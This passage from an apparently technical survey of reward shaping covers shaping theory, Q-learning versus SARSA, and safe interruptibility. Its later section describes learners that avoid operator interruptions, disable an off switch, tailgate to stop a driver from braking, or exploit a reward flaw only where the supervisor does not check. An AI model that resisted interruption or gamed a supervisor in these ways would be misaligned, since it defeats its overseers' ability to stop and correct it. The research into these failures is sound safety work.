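At the start this is true by construction. Suppose it is true before some update, and write Q for the shaped learner's table, so that the other table is Q + Φ. The learners take action a in state s, receive the task reward r and arrive in s′. For the shaped learner, the target minus the present entry is

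r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

For the unshaped learner it is

r + γ · max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so γΦ(s′) can be taken out of the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. Both learners therefore change their entries by the same amount, and the entries still differ by Φ(s).

Two updates in the corridor show this. States 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, γ is 0.9, and the step size is 0.5. The shaped learner's table starts at zero.

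| Step | Shaped learner | Unshaped learner with the higher start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0 + 0.5 × (2.4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 1.2 | 3 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 6 − 3) = 4.2 |
| 3 to G | 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 6 − 0) = 2 | 6 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 8 |

The entries differ by 3 in state 2 and by 6 in state 3, before and after. The second row also depends on G having a potential of zero.

So far the two learners have taken the same steps by assumption. In practice each chooses its own actions, so for the result to hold, their action probabilities must depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, which are the same in both tables. The ε-greedy rule meets this condition because adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in state s doesn't change which action has the highest value. Softmax meets it too, because the addition multiplies every exp(Q/τ) by the same factor, which cancels.

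The two learners would behave differently if they picked actions in proportion to their Q-values. After the updates above, the shaped learner has Q-values of 0 for left and 2 for right in state 3, so it would always go right. The other learner has 6 and 8, so it would go right 57% of the time.

For SARSA, the Q-value of the next action replaces the maximum in both expressions. That Q-value is also higher by Φ(s′) in the unshaped table, so the proof still holds. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to versions such as SARSA(λ), which also adjust earlier entries. These versions adjust each entry by a single shared error multiplied by that entry's weight, and the error is the same for both learners.

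Wiewiora therefore advises designers of tabular learners to put the potential into the initial Q-values and leave the reward unchanged. This also avoids using the wrong discount factor in F or giving a terminal state a nonzero potential. Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values for R from any initial table, so a badly chosen one can at worst slow learning.

### Optimistic and pessimistic starts

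An initial Q-table is optimistic if its entries lie above the optimal Q-values. Trying an action then tends to lower its entry, so a greedy learner moves on to actions it has tried less often. With a pessimistic table, the entry of the first action that does better than its low initial value rises above the others, and a greedy learner repeats that action even if an untried one is better.

Initial Q-values of zero are pessimistic when the only reward is a positive one at the goal. The learner walks at random until it reaches the goal. Koenig explains in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997) that the average number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

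The corridor is a mild case, since random moves cross its n cells in n(n + 1) steps on average. If going left from any cell instead sent the learner back to state 1, it would need to go right n times in a row, which takes 2^(n + 1) − 2 random steps on average. That is 14 steps for three cells and about 2.1 million for twenty.

Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that the designer can prevent this by either penalizing every step or raising the starting values. With a reward of −1 per step and all starting values at zero, the number of steps to the goal grows no faster than n³, where n is now the number of states. The result assumes that actions are deterministic, that the learner can get from any state to any other, that the step size is 1 and that the learner is always greedy.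 It covers only the first arrival at the goal, not the time needed to learn the shortest route.

In the twenty-cell corridor with the long fall back, such a learner needs at most 651 steps when γ is 1, however it breaks ties. The sum of all entries in the table, minus the highest entry in the learner's current state, falls by exactly 1 with each move to a different cell. No entry can fall below its optimal value, and the optimal values add up to −630, so the learner can make at most 630 such moves. It can also bump into the wall at most 21 times, because each bump lowers the entry for that action by 1 and its optimal value is −21.

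In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons construct a set of states in which any method that starts without knowing where actions lead may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, so no such method can improve on n³ growth in every task. They also show that a learner that builds a map as it explores never needs more steps than Q-learning. In some tasks, the number of steps it needs grows only as n², while Q-learning's can grow as n³.

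Koenig proves the same n³ bound for a goal reward of 1, with discounting, if every entry starts at 1. Wiewiora's equivalence helps explain why the two remedies work alike. For example, if states 1, 2 and 3 of the ordinary corridor have a potential of 10 and G has a potential of 0, then with γ = 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for every step except the last, and −10 for the step into G. This step penalty has the same effect as starting every entry 10 higher. The potential gives no information about which way to go, but it stops the learner from walking at random.

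A potential that steers the learner away from the goal can slow learning. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 6, 3 and 0, and a greedy learner uses them as starting values with a step size of 0.5. If it goes right from state 1, the value of going right there falls from 6 to 4.35. If it then returns to state 1, it moves left into the wall seven times before the value of going left drops below 4.35 and it tries going right again.

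### The grid experiments of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on an undiscounted grid world with a reward of −1 per step. In Klassen's account, the start and the goal are in opposite corners of a square grid, and the learner tries to move in one of four directions. It succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves in a random direction. Because any attempted move can randomly take the learner towards the goal, every policy eventually reaches it, so the theorem applies even with γ = 1.

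The potential is an estimate of how much reward the learner will still lose. Away from the edges, random slips cancel out on average, so an attempt to approach the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress. From a cell at Manhattan distance d (the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal), the trip takes about d/0.8 steps. The potential is therefore

Φ(s) = −d/0.8.

The experiments compared this potential, the same potential at half strength and no shaping.

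In a second task, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed. With t fixed, the potential rises by t/5 at each flag and stays constant between flags. Another version used a more finely tuned estimate.

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, include this work among the experiments in which shaping sped up learning, but point out that it does not establish which shaping rewards help and which cause delay.

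For a cell 18 moves from the goal, the estimated value is −22.5. If the tables began at zero, full-strength shaping has the same effect as starting that cell's values at −22.5, and half-strength shaping corresponds to −11.25. The equivalence suggests that the half-strength learner explores more than the full-strength one because its starting values are still optimistic. The unshaped learner starts at 0, which is more optimistic still. Because every step has a negative reward, it already explores systematically, so it is a stronger baseline than a learner that wanders at random until it finds a reward.

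### The ideal potential and why it is rarely available

Ng and colleagues' estimate aims at the optimal value function V∗, which assigns to each state the highest optimal Q-value there. With Φ = V∗, the average shaped reward for an action is

Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s),

which is zero for the best action and minus the action gap for any other. In the corridor the potentials are 8.1, 9 and 10. Each step right then gives a shaped reward of exactly 0, while going left gives −0.81, −1.71 or −1.9. The learner no longer has to wait for news from the goal, because the immediate reward already ranks the actions correctly.

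Using V∗ as the potential requires solving the Bellman equation first, which leaves the learner little to learn. In practice, designers estimate the potential from a simpler version of the problem, for example as the distance to the goal with obstacles left out.

Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V∗ as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied the starting values. With every entry at −1 or at 1, Q-learning did not converge within 100,000 steps. With zero it converged quickly, but its performance took much longer to settle. A start very slightly below zero solved that problem. (They print it as 0.01, but their argument calls for −0.01.)

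The first update of an entry explains these results. If every entry starts at q, the target is R + F + γq, so the update raises the entry only if

R + F > (1 − γ)q.

With the ideal potential, the best action has a shaped reward of 0, so its entry rises only if the starting value q is negative. If q is 0, the entry stays level with those of untried actions, and the learner cannot tell them apart. If q is too low, the entries of bad actions rise too. For example, with a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, V∗ is about 0.09 in the starting corner, and bumping into the wall there raises that action's entry if q is below −0.09. This leaves a narrow range for q, between −0.09 and 0, which includes −0.01 but is far above −1.

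Optimism therefore helps a learner with no prior information, because it has to try everything. When the potential is accurate, slight pessimism can be better because it lets the learner settle on a good action as soon as it finds one.

### Shifting a potential by a constant

Setting the starting values is easy in a table but harder in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead. They subtract b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every state that is not terminal, which adds b to the shaping reward of every step except the last. They choose

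b = (1 − γ)q − r,

where r is the task reward for an ordinary step. The first update then raises an entry exactly when the original shaping reward for that step is positive.

They tested this with Q-learning on a grid, with γ = 0.95, a step size of 0.1 and ε = 0.05. One version of the task gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other gave −1 for every step. The formula gives these values of b:

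| Starting value q | b with a reward only at the goal | b with −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

With a reward only at the goal, the learner reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the starting value. With the other values of b tested, its performance did not improve in that time.

This may seem to conflict with the theorem, since a constant added to the potential cannot change the best policy and says nothing about which states are better. But the theorem concerns only the optimal policies. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the shift changes the effective starting table. Adding the shifted potential to q gives

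Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ),

in which q no longer appears. The second term is the value of wandering forever, which is 0 in the first task and −20 in the second. The formula for b thus cancels whatever start the table had and puts the potential on top of the value of never finishing.

The shift has to leave out terminal states, whose potential must stay at zero, and this caused trouble in the version with −1 per step. The matching b puts the potentials of ordinary states near −20, so a step that ends the episode earns a shaping reward of about 20. Episodes also stopped after 250 steps, and the learner got the same large reward for reaching the cell where that happened. Some runs got stuck returning to such a cell, while others converged very quickly, and averages over five runs hide this difference. In this version too, only the matching b gave fast learning. Some runs with other values of b improved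 towards the end, which Müller and Kudenko attribute to the optimism that the −1 step rewards create.

### When discounting hides progress

The sign of a shaping reward can also be wrong for a single step, even if the potential ranks the states correctly. Suppose the potential on a 25-by-25 grid rises evenly from 0 in the starting corner to 1 next to the goal's value at the far corner, so that each of the 48 steps adds 1/48. With γ = 0.95, a step towards the goal earns

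0.95 × (Φ + 1/48) − Φ = 0.0198 − 0.05Φ,

which is negative once Φ exceeds about 0.4. For the last 60% of the way, progress earns a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko therefore let the potential grow by a constant factor per step. With the base of 32 that they use, the factor on this grid is about 1.075, enough to outweigh the 5% that discounting takes away.

Negative potentials have the opposite fault. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a step away from a cell at distance d earns 0.05d − 0.95, which is positive when d is greater than 19. Multiplying the potential by a constant does not change this threshold. In a long corridor with a reward only at the goal, a step in either direction raises its Q-table entry at first, so a greedy learner may keep moving away from the goal.

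This may have happened in an experiment in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis* (Grześ, 2010). The task, RW-128, was a random walk with γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal. Learning with the negative potential did not converge, and Grześ gives results only for the positive one.

### How far ahead the learner has to look

Laud and DeJong measure the difficulty of a reward by its reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before it receives accurate feedback. A task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold for every state the optimal policy can reach. First, looking only H steps ahead is enough to identify the best first action, with at most a chosen probability of error. Second, the returns are not too noisy compared with the difference between the best plan and the alternatives.

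The three-cell corridor has a reward horizon of 3, because the learner in state 1 needs at least three steps to get a reward. With potentials of 0, 3 and 6, the horizon is 1, because the shaped reward for going right is higher than for going left in every cell.

Larger potentials can lengthen the horizon. With potentials of 0, 12 and 24, a learner that looks H steps ahead can end in state 3 with a leftover of 0.9^H × 24, which later shaping rewards would cancel. Reaching the goal from state 1 is worth only 8.1, and the leftover does not fall below that until H is 11. The horizon is 3 without shaping, 1 with the moderate potential and 11 with the large one, although the best policy is the same in all three cases.

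To show why this matters, Laud and DeJong analyse a simple algorithm. When it reaches a state whose best action it does not yet know, it tries every plan of length H from there, many times each, and keeps the first action of the best plan. It stops after enough episodes in a row that visit only known states. They assume that every episode starts in the same state and has a maximum length. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with H but does not depend on the total number of states. In state 1 of a corridor with twenty cells, the algorithm would have to compare 2²⁰ (about a million) plans without shaping, but only two with a reward horizon of 1.

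This algorithm is not Q-learning, so Laud and DeJong also ran an experiment with Q-learning and ε-greedy exploration. The task was to make a simulated two-legged machine walk as far as possible in about 30 actions. They took the best shaping reward from their earlier work and, every 1, 5 or 15 actions, gave the learner the average of that reward over those actions. The table shows how many episodes passed before the machine averaged 11 metres, over ten runs.

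| Shaping reward | Episodes |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Learners that received more frequent feedback learned faster, as the theory predicts. But the experiment also reduced the amount of shaping reward as it increased the delay. A learner that receives the average reward once every five actions gets only a fifth of the total for those actions, so some of the slowdown may come from the smaller reward.

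### How much of the task the learner can ignore

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, ask how many states a learner can leave unexplored if it has a rough estimate of V∗. They assume that the estimate, Ṽ, satisfies V∗ ≤ βṼ in every state, for some β ≥ 1. Unlike Q-learning, their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. They also assume that episodes have a fixed length H, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no state can occur at two different times in an episode.

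The algorithm uses the estimate to scale a bonus for rarely tried actions and to cap the value of each state at βṼ, but never includes it in the reward. If an action's value would be clearly below V∗ even with the next state valued at its cap, the algorithm soon stops choosing that action. It then also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions.

The same test in the discounted corridor shows how accurate the estimate must be. Suppose Ṽ is exactly right in state 1, at 8.1, but the designer can guarantee only that it is within a factor of 1.2 of the true value. Going left from state 2 is then worth at most 0.9 × 1.2 × 8.1 = 8.75. Going right is worth 9, so the learner can rule out going left. With a factor of 1.5, the upper bound rises to 10.9, so the learner has to explore to the left.

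Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the total reward lost over T episodes, compared with an optimal policy. Leaving out logarithms, its main term is proportional to

H · β · (largest Ṽ) · √(remaining states × actions × T).

The standard bound has H in place of β times the largest Ṽ, and it counts all states. Because the main term grows with the square root of the number of states, ruling out half of them lowers it by only about 29%. A second term accounts for the learning needed to rule them out. It grows logarithmically with T, but it is large when the actions to be ruled out are only slightly worse than the best one.

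In simulated mazes, the algorithm lost less reward with the estimate than without it, and capping the values usually helped more than scaling the bonus. The gain was much larger in a corridor with the start in the middle than in one with the start at the end, because the estimate let the learner skip the half that led away from the goal. With the start at the end, the learner had to cover almost every cell anyway. The estimates were made by multiplying the true V∗ by random factors, so the simulations show how much a good estimate helps a learner that already has one. Factors of up to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but much larger ones slowed learning, especially in the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal.

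## Does it matter whether the learner is Q-learning or SARSA?

The same added reward can lead Q-learning and SARSA to different policies, because only SARSA's value estimates include the rewards from future random actions, for as long as the learner keeps taking them. An added reward that doesn't change which policy is optimal can still change what SARSA learns, and one that makes a different policy optimal may not change SARSA's policy.

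### A deeper cliff

Sutton and Barto compare the two algorithms on a grid with the start and the goal in the bottom corners and a cliff between them. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. There is no discounting, and both learners use ε = 0.1.

Q-learning soon learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. During training, Q-learning collects less reward per episode than SARSA because its random steps sometimes take it over the edge.

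The usual grid is 12 cells wide and 4 high, so the shortest path takes 13 steps and passes through the ten cells directly above the cliff. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the learner has a 2.5% chance of accidentally stepping down from each of these cells, and it falls on about 22% of its attempts. Each fall carries a penalty of 100, so the average penalty from falling is about 22 per attempt. A path one row higher is only two steps longer.

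Changing the penalty for a fall amounts to adding a reward. Suppose ε is 0.01, so that a learner on the edge path falls on about 2.5% of its attempts. If the penalty for a fall is 10, the average loss is 0.25 per attempt, plus a fraction of a step for starting again. This is less than the loss from the two or more extra steps on a path further from the edge, so SARSA does best along the edge. If the designer adds −990 to every step into the cliff, the average loss rises to 25, and SARSA does better further up. The optimal policy never steps into the cliff, so under both penalties its return is −13 and Q-learning converges to the values of the edge path.

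SARSA's detour earns more reward than the shorter path if the learner keeps exploring. If the designer turns exploration off after training, the detour only wastes steps.

### A bonus that misleads only Q-learning

In the corridor, exploration can make SARSA less vulnerable than Q-learning to a badly chosen bonus. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of c for every step right, Q-learning learns to turn round in state 3 once c exceeds about 2.68. The threshold is slightly higher for SARSA with ε held at 0.2.

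Such a learner takes the lower-valued action one time in ten. Let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the expected returns from the three states when right has the higher Q-value everywhere:

V₁ = 0.9 × (c + γV₂) + 0.1 × γV₁

V₂ = 0.9 × (c + γV₃) + 0.1 × γV₁

V₃ = 0.9 × (10 + c) + 0.1 × γV₂

In state 3, going right is worth 10 + c and going left is worth γV₂. The threshold is the value of c at which these are equal, so V₂ = (10 + c)/0.9. The third equation then gives V₃ = 10 + c, and the first gives V₁ = (9 + 1.8c)/0.91. Putting all three into the second equation leaves

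11.11 + 1.111c = 8.99 + 1.888c,

which gives c = 2.73. Right is still the better action in states 1 and 2 at that point.

At c = 2.70, the two algorithms therefore learn different policies:

| Algorithm | Q(3, left) | Q(3, right) | Greedy action in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 12.79 | 12.70 | Left |
| SARSA, ε = 0.2 | 12.68 | 12.70 | Right |

Going right ends the episode, so later random actions cannot affect its value. SARSA assigns a lower value to going left because some of the steps that follow go the wrong way.

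With exploration switched off, SARSA's policy reaches G from state 1 in three steps, and Q-learning's never reaches it. If both learners keep exploring with ε = 0.2, SARSA takes 3.6 steps on average and Q-learning takes about 23, because Q-learning enters G only through a random action. However, the margins in the table are small and SARSA's targets vary with its random actions, so with a constant step size its greedy action in state 3 may keep switching.

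### Fading exploration and potentials

The difference disappears as exploration fades. Solving the same equations for other values of ε shows SARSA's threshold falling towards Q-learning's:

| Lasting ε | SARSA's threshold for c |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.91 |
| 0.2 | 2.73 |
| 0.1 | 2.70 |
| Approaching 0 | 2.68 |

At c = 2.70, a SARSA learner that gradually reduces ε will start turning round before it reaches the goal once ε falls below about 0.11. On the cliff, SARSA would eventually learn the shortest path under the same schedule.

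Poole and Mackworth give a clearer example of the switch. In one state of their problem, Q-learning learns a value of 23.28 for going up and 19.48 for going right. With SARSA and 20% exploration, the values are 7.90 and 9.27. Going right now has the higher value because going up leads to a state where random actions are dangerous. With 10% exploration, the values are 13.95 and 13.04, so going up has the higher value again.

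Potential-based shaping is safe for both algorithms at any ε because it lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), under any policy, including one that keeps taking random actions. For example, in the corridor with potentials of 0, 3 and 6 and ε = 0.2, SARSA's values in state 3 fall from 7.75 to 1.75 for left and from 10 to 4 for right, so right still has the higher value.

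SARSA is guaranteed to learn the same policy with shaping as it would under R alone, but that policy may not be optimal for R. In the cliff-walking task, a SARSA learner that keeps exploring would still take the detour.

### When an operator overrides the learner

A person or a safety system may also force a learner to take an action its own policy would not choose. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or get more reward by carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The interruptions leave the task reward unchanged but reduce how much of it the robot gets by working outside, so the robot may learn to stay inside.

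They describe interruptions with three terms. I(s) is the probability that the situation in state s calls for an interruption, π_INT is the policy the learner is then supposed to follow, and θ is the probability that it complies. On each step, the learner follows π_INT with probability θ · I(s) and its own policy otherwise. The designer sets θ as part of the learner, so θ is not the probability that somebody presses a button.

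The learner's own policy is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, some schedule of θ that rises to 1 makes that policy optimal in the limit. The definition compares the policy's return with the optimal return from the situations the interrupted learner actually reaches, assuming no further interruptions. The strong version requires the shortfall to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the shortfall's average over time.

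Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has the strong property under these conditions:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, and the learner can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the step sizes meet the usual two requirements.
- The learner's own policy becomes greedy in the limit.
- The learner still tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.

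The proof uses the standard convergence theorem. Q-learning's target uses the best next action, whichever action the learner takes next, so a forced action affects only which entries the learner updates and how often.

SARSA does not have even the weak property. The counterexample has two states, A and B, with γ = 0.5. Staying in A gives 0.9, moving from A to B gives 1, and moving back gives 1. Going back and forth is therefore worth 2, compared with 1.8 for staying in A. Suppose an operator often interrupts the learner in B and forces it to take an action that gives 0. If this happens at least half the time, going back and forth is worth less than 1.75. SARSA therefore learns to stay in A, where nobody interrupts it, and would stay there even if the interruptions stopped.

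### Repairing SARSA's update

A small change makes SARSA safely interruptible. After arriving in s′, the learner draws an action ã from its own ε-greedy policy and uses it in the update, even if the operator forces a different action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, ã) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the table in the example already holds the optimal Q-values. In B, the learner's preferred action is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 1. When the learner steps from A to B and is interrupted there, ordinary SARSA's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the learner draws its preferred action, the altered rule's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as Q-learning's. With fading exploration, the altered rule converges to the optimal Q-values under the conditions listed above.

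An added reward can do the same job. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, considers a learner that changes from reward R₀ and policy π₀ to reward R₁ and policy π₁. To keep it from resisting the change or seeking it, the designer pays it the difference between the two expected values,

V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁),

as the learner itself estimates them. If the change would reduce its expected return from 10 to 4, it receives 6.

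An interruption changes the policy but not the reward. Q-learning's estimates do not depend on the policy it follows, so the two values are equal and the payment is zero. For SARSA, Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, derives a correction of

αγ · [ Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′) ],

where a is the action the learner would have taken in s′ and a′ is the one it was forced to take. This is the amount to add directly to the table entry. A designer who pays it through the reward has to leave out α, because the update multiplies the reward by α anyway. In the example the payment is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, which raises the target from 1.5 to 2.

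If the reward is going to change, choosing the compensation involves a trade-off. With exact compensation, a reward-maximising agent behaves perfectly before the change but has no reason to preserve the arrangement. Armstrong points out that it would lose nothing by deleting itself and handing over to a program that keeps maximising the old reward. Subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward gives the agent a reason to prepare for the change, but for some pairs of rewards it will then give up some of the old reward beforehand.

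### Which action goes into the table

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend these results beyond interruptions. They add to a Markov decision process a rule that gives the probability of each executed action based on the state and the learner's policy. The rule can represent an operator, a ban on certain actions, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the learner proceed.

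Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove that when a learner's actions may be modified before they are executed, Q-learning still converges to the optimal Q-values of the unmodified problem if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The same holds for "virtual" SARSA, which draws the next action for its update from the learner's own policy, if exploration also fades. "Empirical" SARSA uses the executed action instead and converges to values that account for future modifications, but only if its equations have a solution, and sometimes they have none. Virtual SARSA is on-policy and ignores modifications, so knowing whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy is not enough to predict how it will respond to them.

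Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms on two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner on its way to the goal unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the learner can pick up whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA ignored these modifications in both grids, so they left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA took them into account, so it avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

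A designer can get the better behaviour in both tasks by choosing which action to record. If the table credits the result of a drunken step to the action the learner chose, the randomness becomes part of the transition probabilities, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The same choice would undo its indifference to interruptions. In the two-state example, a Q-learner that recorded its intended action in B would find that this action often gives 0, and it would learn to stay in A. **Q-learning ignores interruptions only if it updates the entry for the action that was executed.**

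Ignoring interventions can also reduce the learner's reward while they last. In a third experiment, the learner chose between a simulated and a real version of a task. Completing the task gave a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gave 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the learner chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor made the learner abort with a reward of −3.

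In all 100 runs, Q-learning and virtual SARSA chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical SARSA chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1. An evolutionary method, which searches directly for policies with a high total reward, completed the task in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual SARSA may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

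### Limited time and limited exploration

Safe interruptibility is a property in the limit, and the theorem does not bound how long interruptions may affect the policy. The theorem also requires the learner to disobey some interruptions. Suppose an operator always forces the learner left in state 3 of the corridor. The learner never enters G, so a Q-table that starts at zero stays at zero. With a step size of 0.5, reaching G three times raises Q(3, right) to 8.75. Three visits to state 3 would be enough for this without interruptions, but a learner that complies 99% of the time and otherwise goes right needs about 300.

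Random exploration does not solve this, since the operator can override the random actions too. Langlois and Everitt warn that an ε-greedy learner may not explore enough when something modifies its actions. Orseau and Armstrong therefore give schedules that work for any pattern of interruptions. In one, after n visits to a state,

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n,

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With m actions, the learner then tries each one with a probability of at least cc′/(mn), and these probabilities add up to infinity. With c′ = 1, it takes 10,000 visits to a state before the learner complies there 99% of the time.

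Their other schedule replaces √n with log t, where t is the total number of steps. With natural logarithms and c′ = 1, the learner still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, and reducing that to 1% takes about 10⁴³ steps. An operator who needs to stop a dangerous action cannot rely on such a learner. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues also call these schedules very slow, but note that the schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. Faster ones may work in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how much faster θ can rise without losing the guarantee.

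El Mhamdi and colleagues also object that the definition depends on the learner reaching an optimal policy, which algorithms often fail to do when several learners share a task. Their alternative still requires enough exploration, but its other condition applies to each update. Given the current tables, state and action, an interruption must not change what the learner writes into its table. Q-learning meets this condition when each learner sees everyone's actions, but ordinary SARSA does not. Even when the condition is met, interruptions can make the learner update some entries much more often than others.

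Q-learning also fails if each learner sees only its own actions. In one example, the driver of the front car sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when the car behind is too close. The car behind can then learn to follow closely, because this keeps the driver from braking. The proposed remedy is to signal every interruption to all the learners and discard the affected experience.

None of these results guarantees that the learner will act well immediately after it regains control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using simulated drones controlled by neural networks with a memory of past observations. Temporary overrides disturbed that memory and raised the risk of a collision after the network regained control. Giving the network information about the interruption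 reduced these collisions by up to 74%. A Q-table has no such memory, but an override can still leave the learner in a state it has rarely visited, where its Q-values are poor.

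## What if the added reward depends on the action or changes during training?

The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers potentials that depend only on the state and stay fixed. Designers often want to go beyond this, because they may know which action is good rather than which state, or may learn something useful halfway through training. Both extensions are possible under certain conditions, but a method published in 2015 was later found not to meet one of them.

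### Potentials for actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Their look-ahead advice is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the learner's next action. The terms cancel along a path as before and leave −Φ(s, a), so the shaped Q-value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). This shift differs between actions in the same state, so it can change their order. The learner therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses, by taking the action with the highest Q + Φ.

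Take the state with two exits, which pay 10 and 8. The designer knows that the first exit is better and gives it a potential of 3:

| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 8 |
| Potential | 3 | 0 |
| Shaped Q-value | 7 | 8 |
| Shaped Q-value plus potential | 10 | 8 |

A learner that forgets to add the potential takes the second exit, although the advice was correct. Stronger advice would only widen the error.

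In the corridor, the same mistake can keep SARSA from settling. Suppose going right in state 3 has a potential of 3 and everything else has 0. While the learner walks right, its values in state 3 are 7 for right and 8.1 for left, so it starts going left there. Going back and forth earns nothing, so the value of left falls below 7 and the learner heads for G again. The next exploratory steps left raise the value of left, and the cycle repeats.

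With the potential added back, look-ahead advice has the same effect as starting each table entry at Φ(s, a). For SARSA, the target minus the present entry is

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a)],

which is the ordinary update of a table containing Q + Φ. A designer with fixed advice can simply write it into the starting table.

Look-back advice uses the previous step instead of the next one:

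F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ.

The learner receives an action's potential immediately and loses it one step later, divided by γ to offset the discount. From any step on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to minus the previous action's potential divided by γ. That amount is the same for every available action, so the learner can choose actions from its table without a correction. But the reward now depends on the previous step, which is not part of the state, so the usual convergence theorem no longer applies. The designer also has to leave out Φ(s, a) on the step that ends an episode, because no later step would subtract it.

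### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential of a state change while the learner is training. If the learner leaves s at time t and arrives in s′ at time t + 1, the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

Each state thus enters the formula with the potential it had when the learner arrived there. The discounted sum along a path is

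[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ₃(s₃) − Φ₂(s₂)] + …

The terms cancel as they do for a fixed potential, under the same conditions, except that on endless paths the potentials must also stay bounded as they change. The total is −Φ₀(s₀), however the potential changes along the way.

The cancellation fails if a program uses the latest potential for both terms. Suppose state 2 of the corridor always has a potential of 0, while state 3 has 6 whenever the learner arrives and drops to 0 as it leaves. With γ = 0.9, the two plans from state 2 are worth:

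| Plan | Correct pair | Latest potential for both terms |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to G | 5.4 + 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 9 | 5.4 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.4 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 5.4/(1 − 0.81) = 28.4 |

With the wrong pair, the learner receives 5.4 every time it arrives in state 3 and no later step subtracts it, so the learner stops going to G.

Fading out a shaping reward can cause the same error. Bahrpeyma points out that a changing weight w has to go inside the potential, as in γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s). If the whole shaping reward is multiplied by wₜ instead, and the weight drops from 1 to 0 while the learner is in state 3 with a potential of 6, the learner keeps the 5.4 it received on arrival. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids the problem, because the potential is then fixed within each episode.

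### What the proof covers

The cancellation works along any single path, wherever the potential comes from. Whether it follows that the best policies stay the same depends, in Bahrpeyma's analysis, on what determines the potential:

| The potential depends on | What follows |
|---|---|
| Time alone | The best policies stay the same, with time counted as part of the state |
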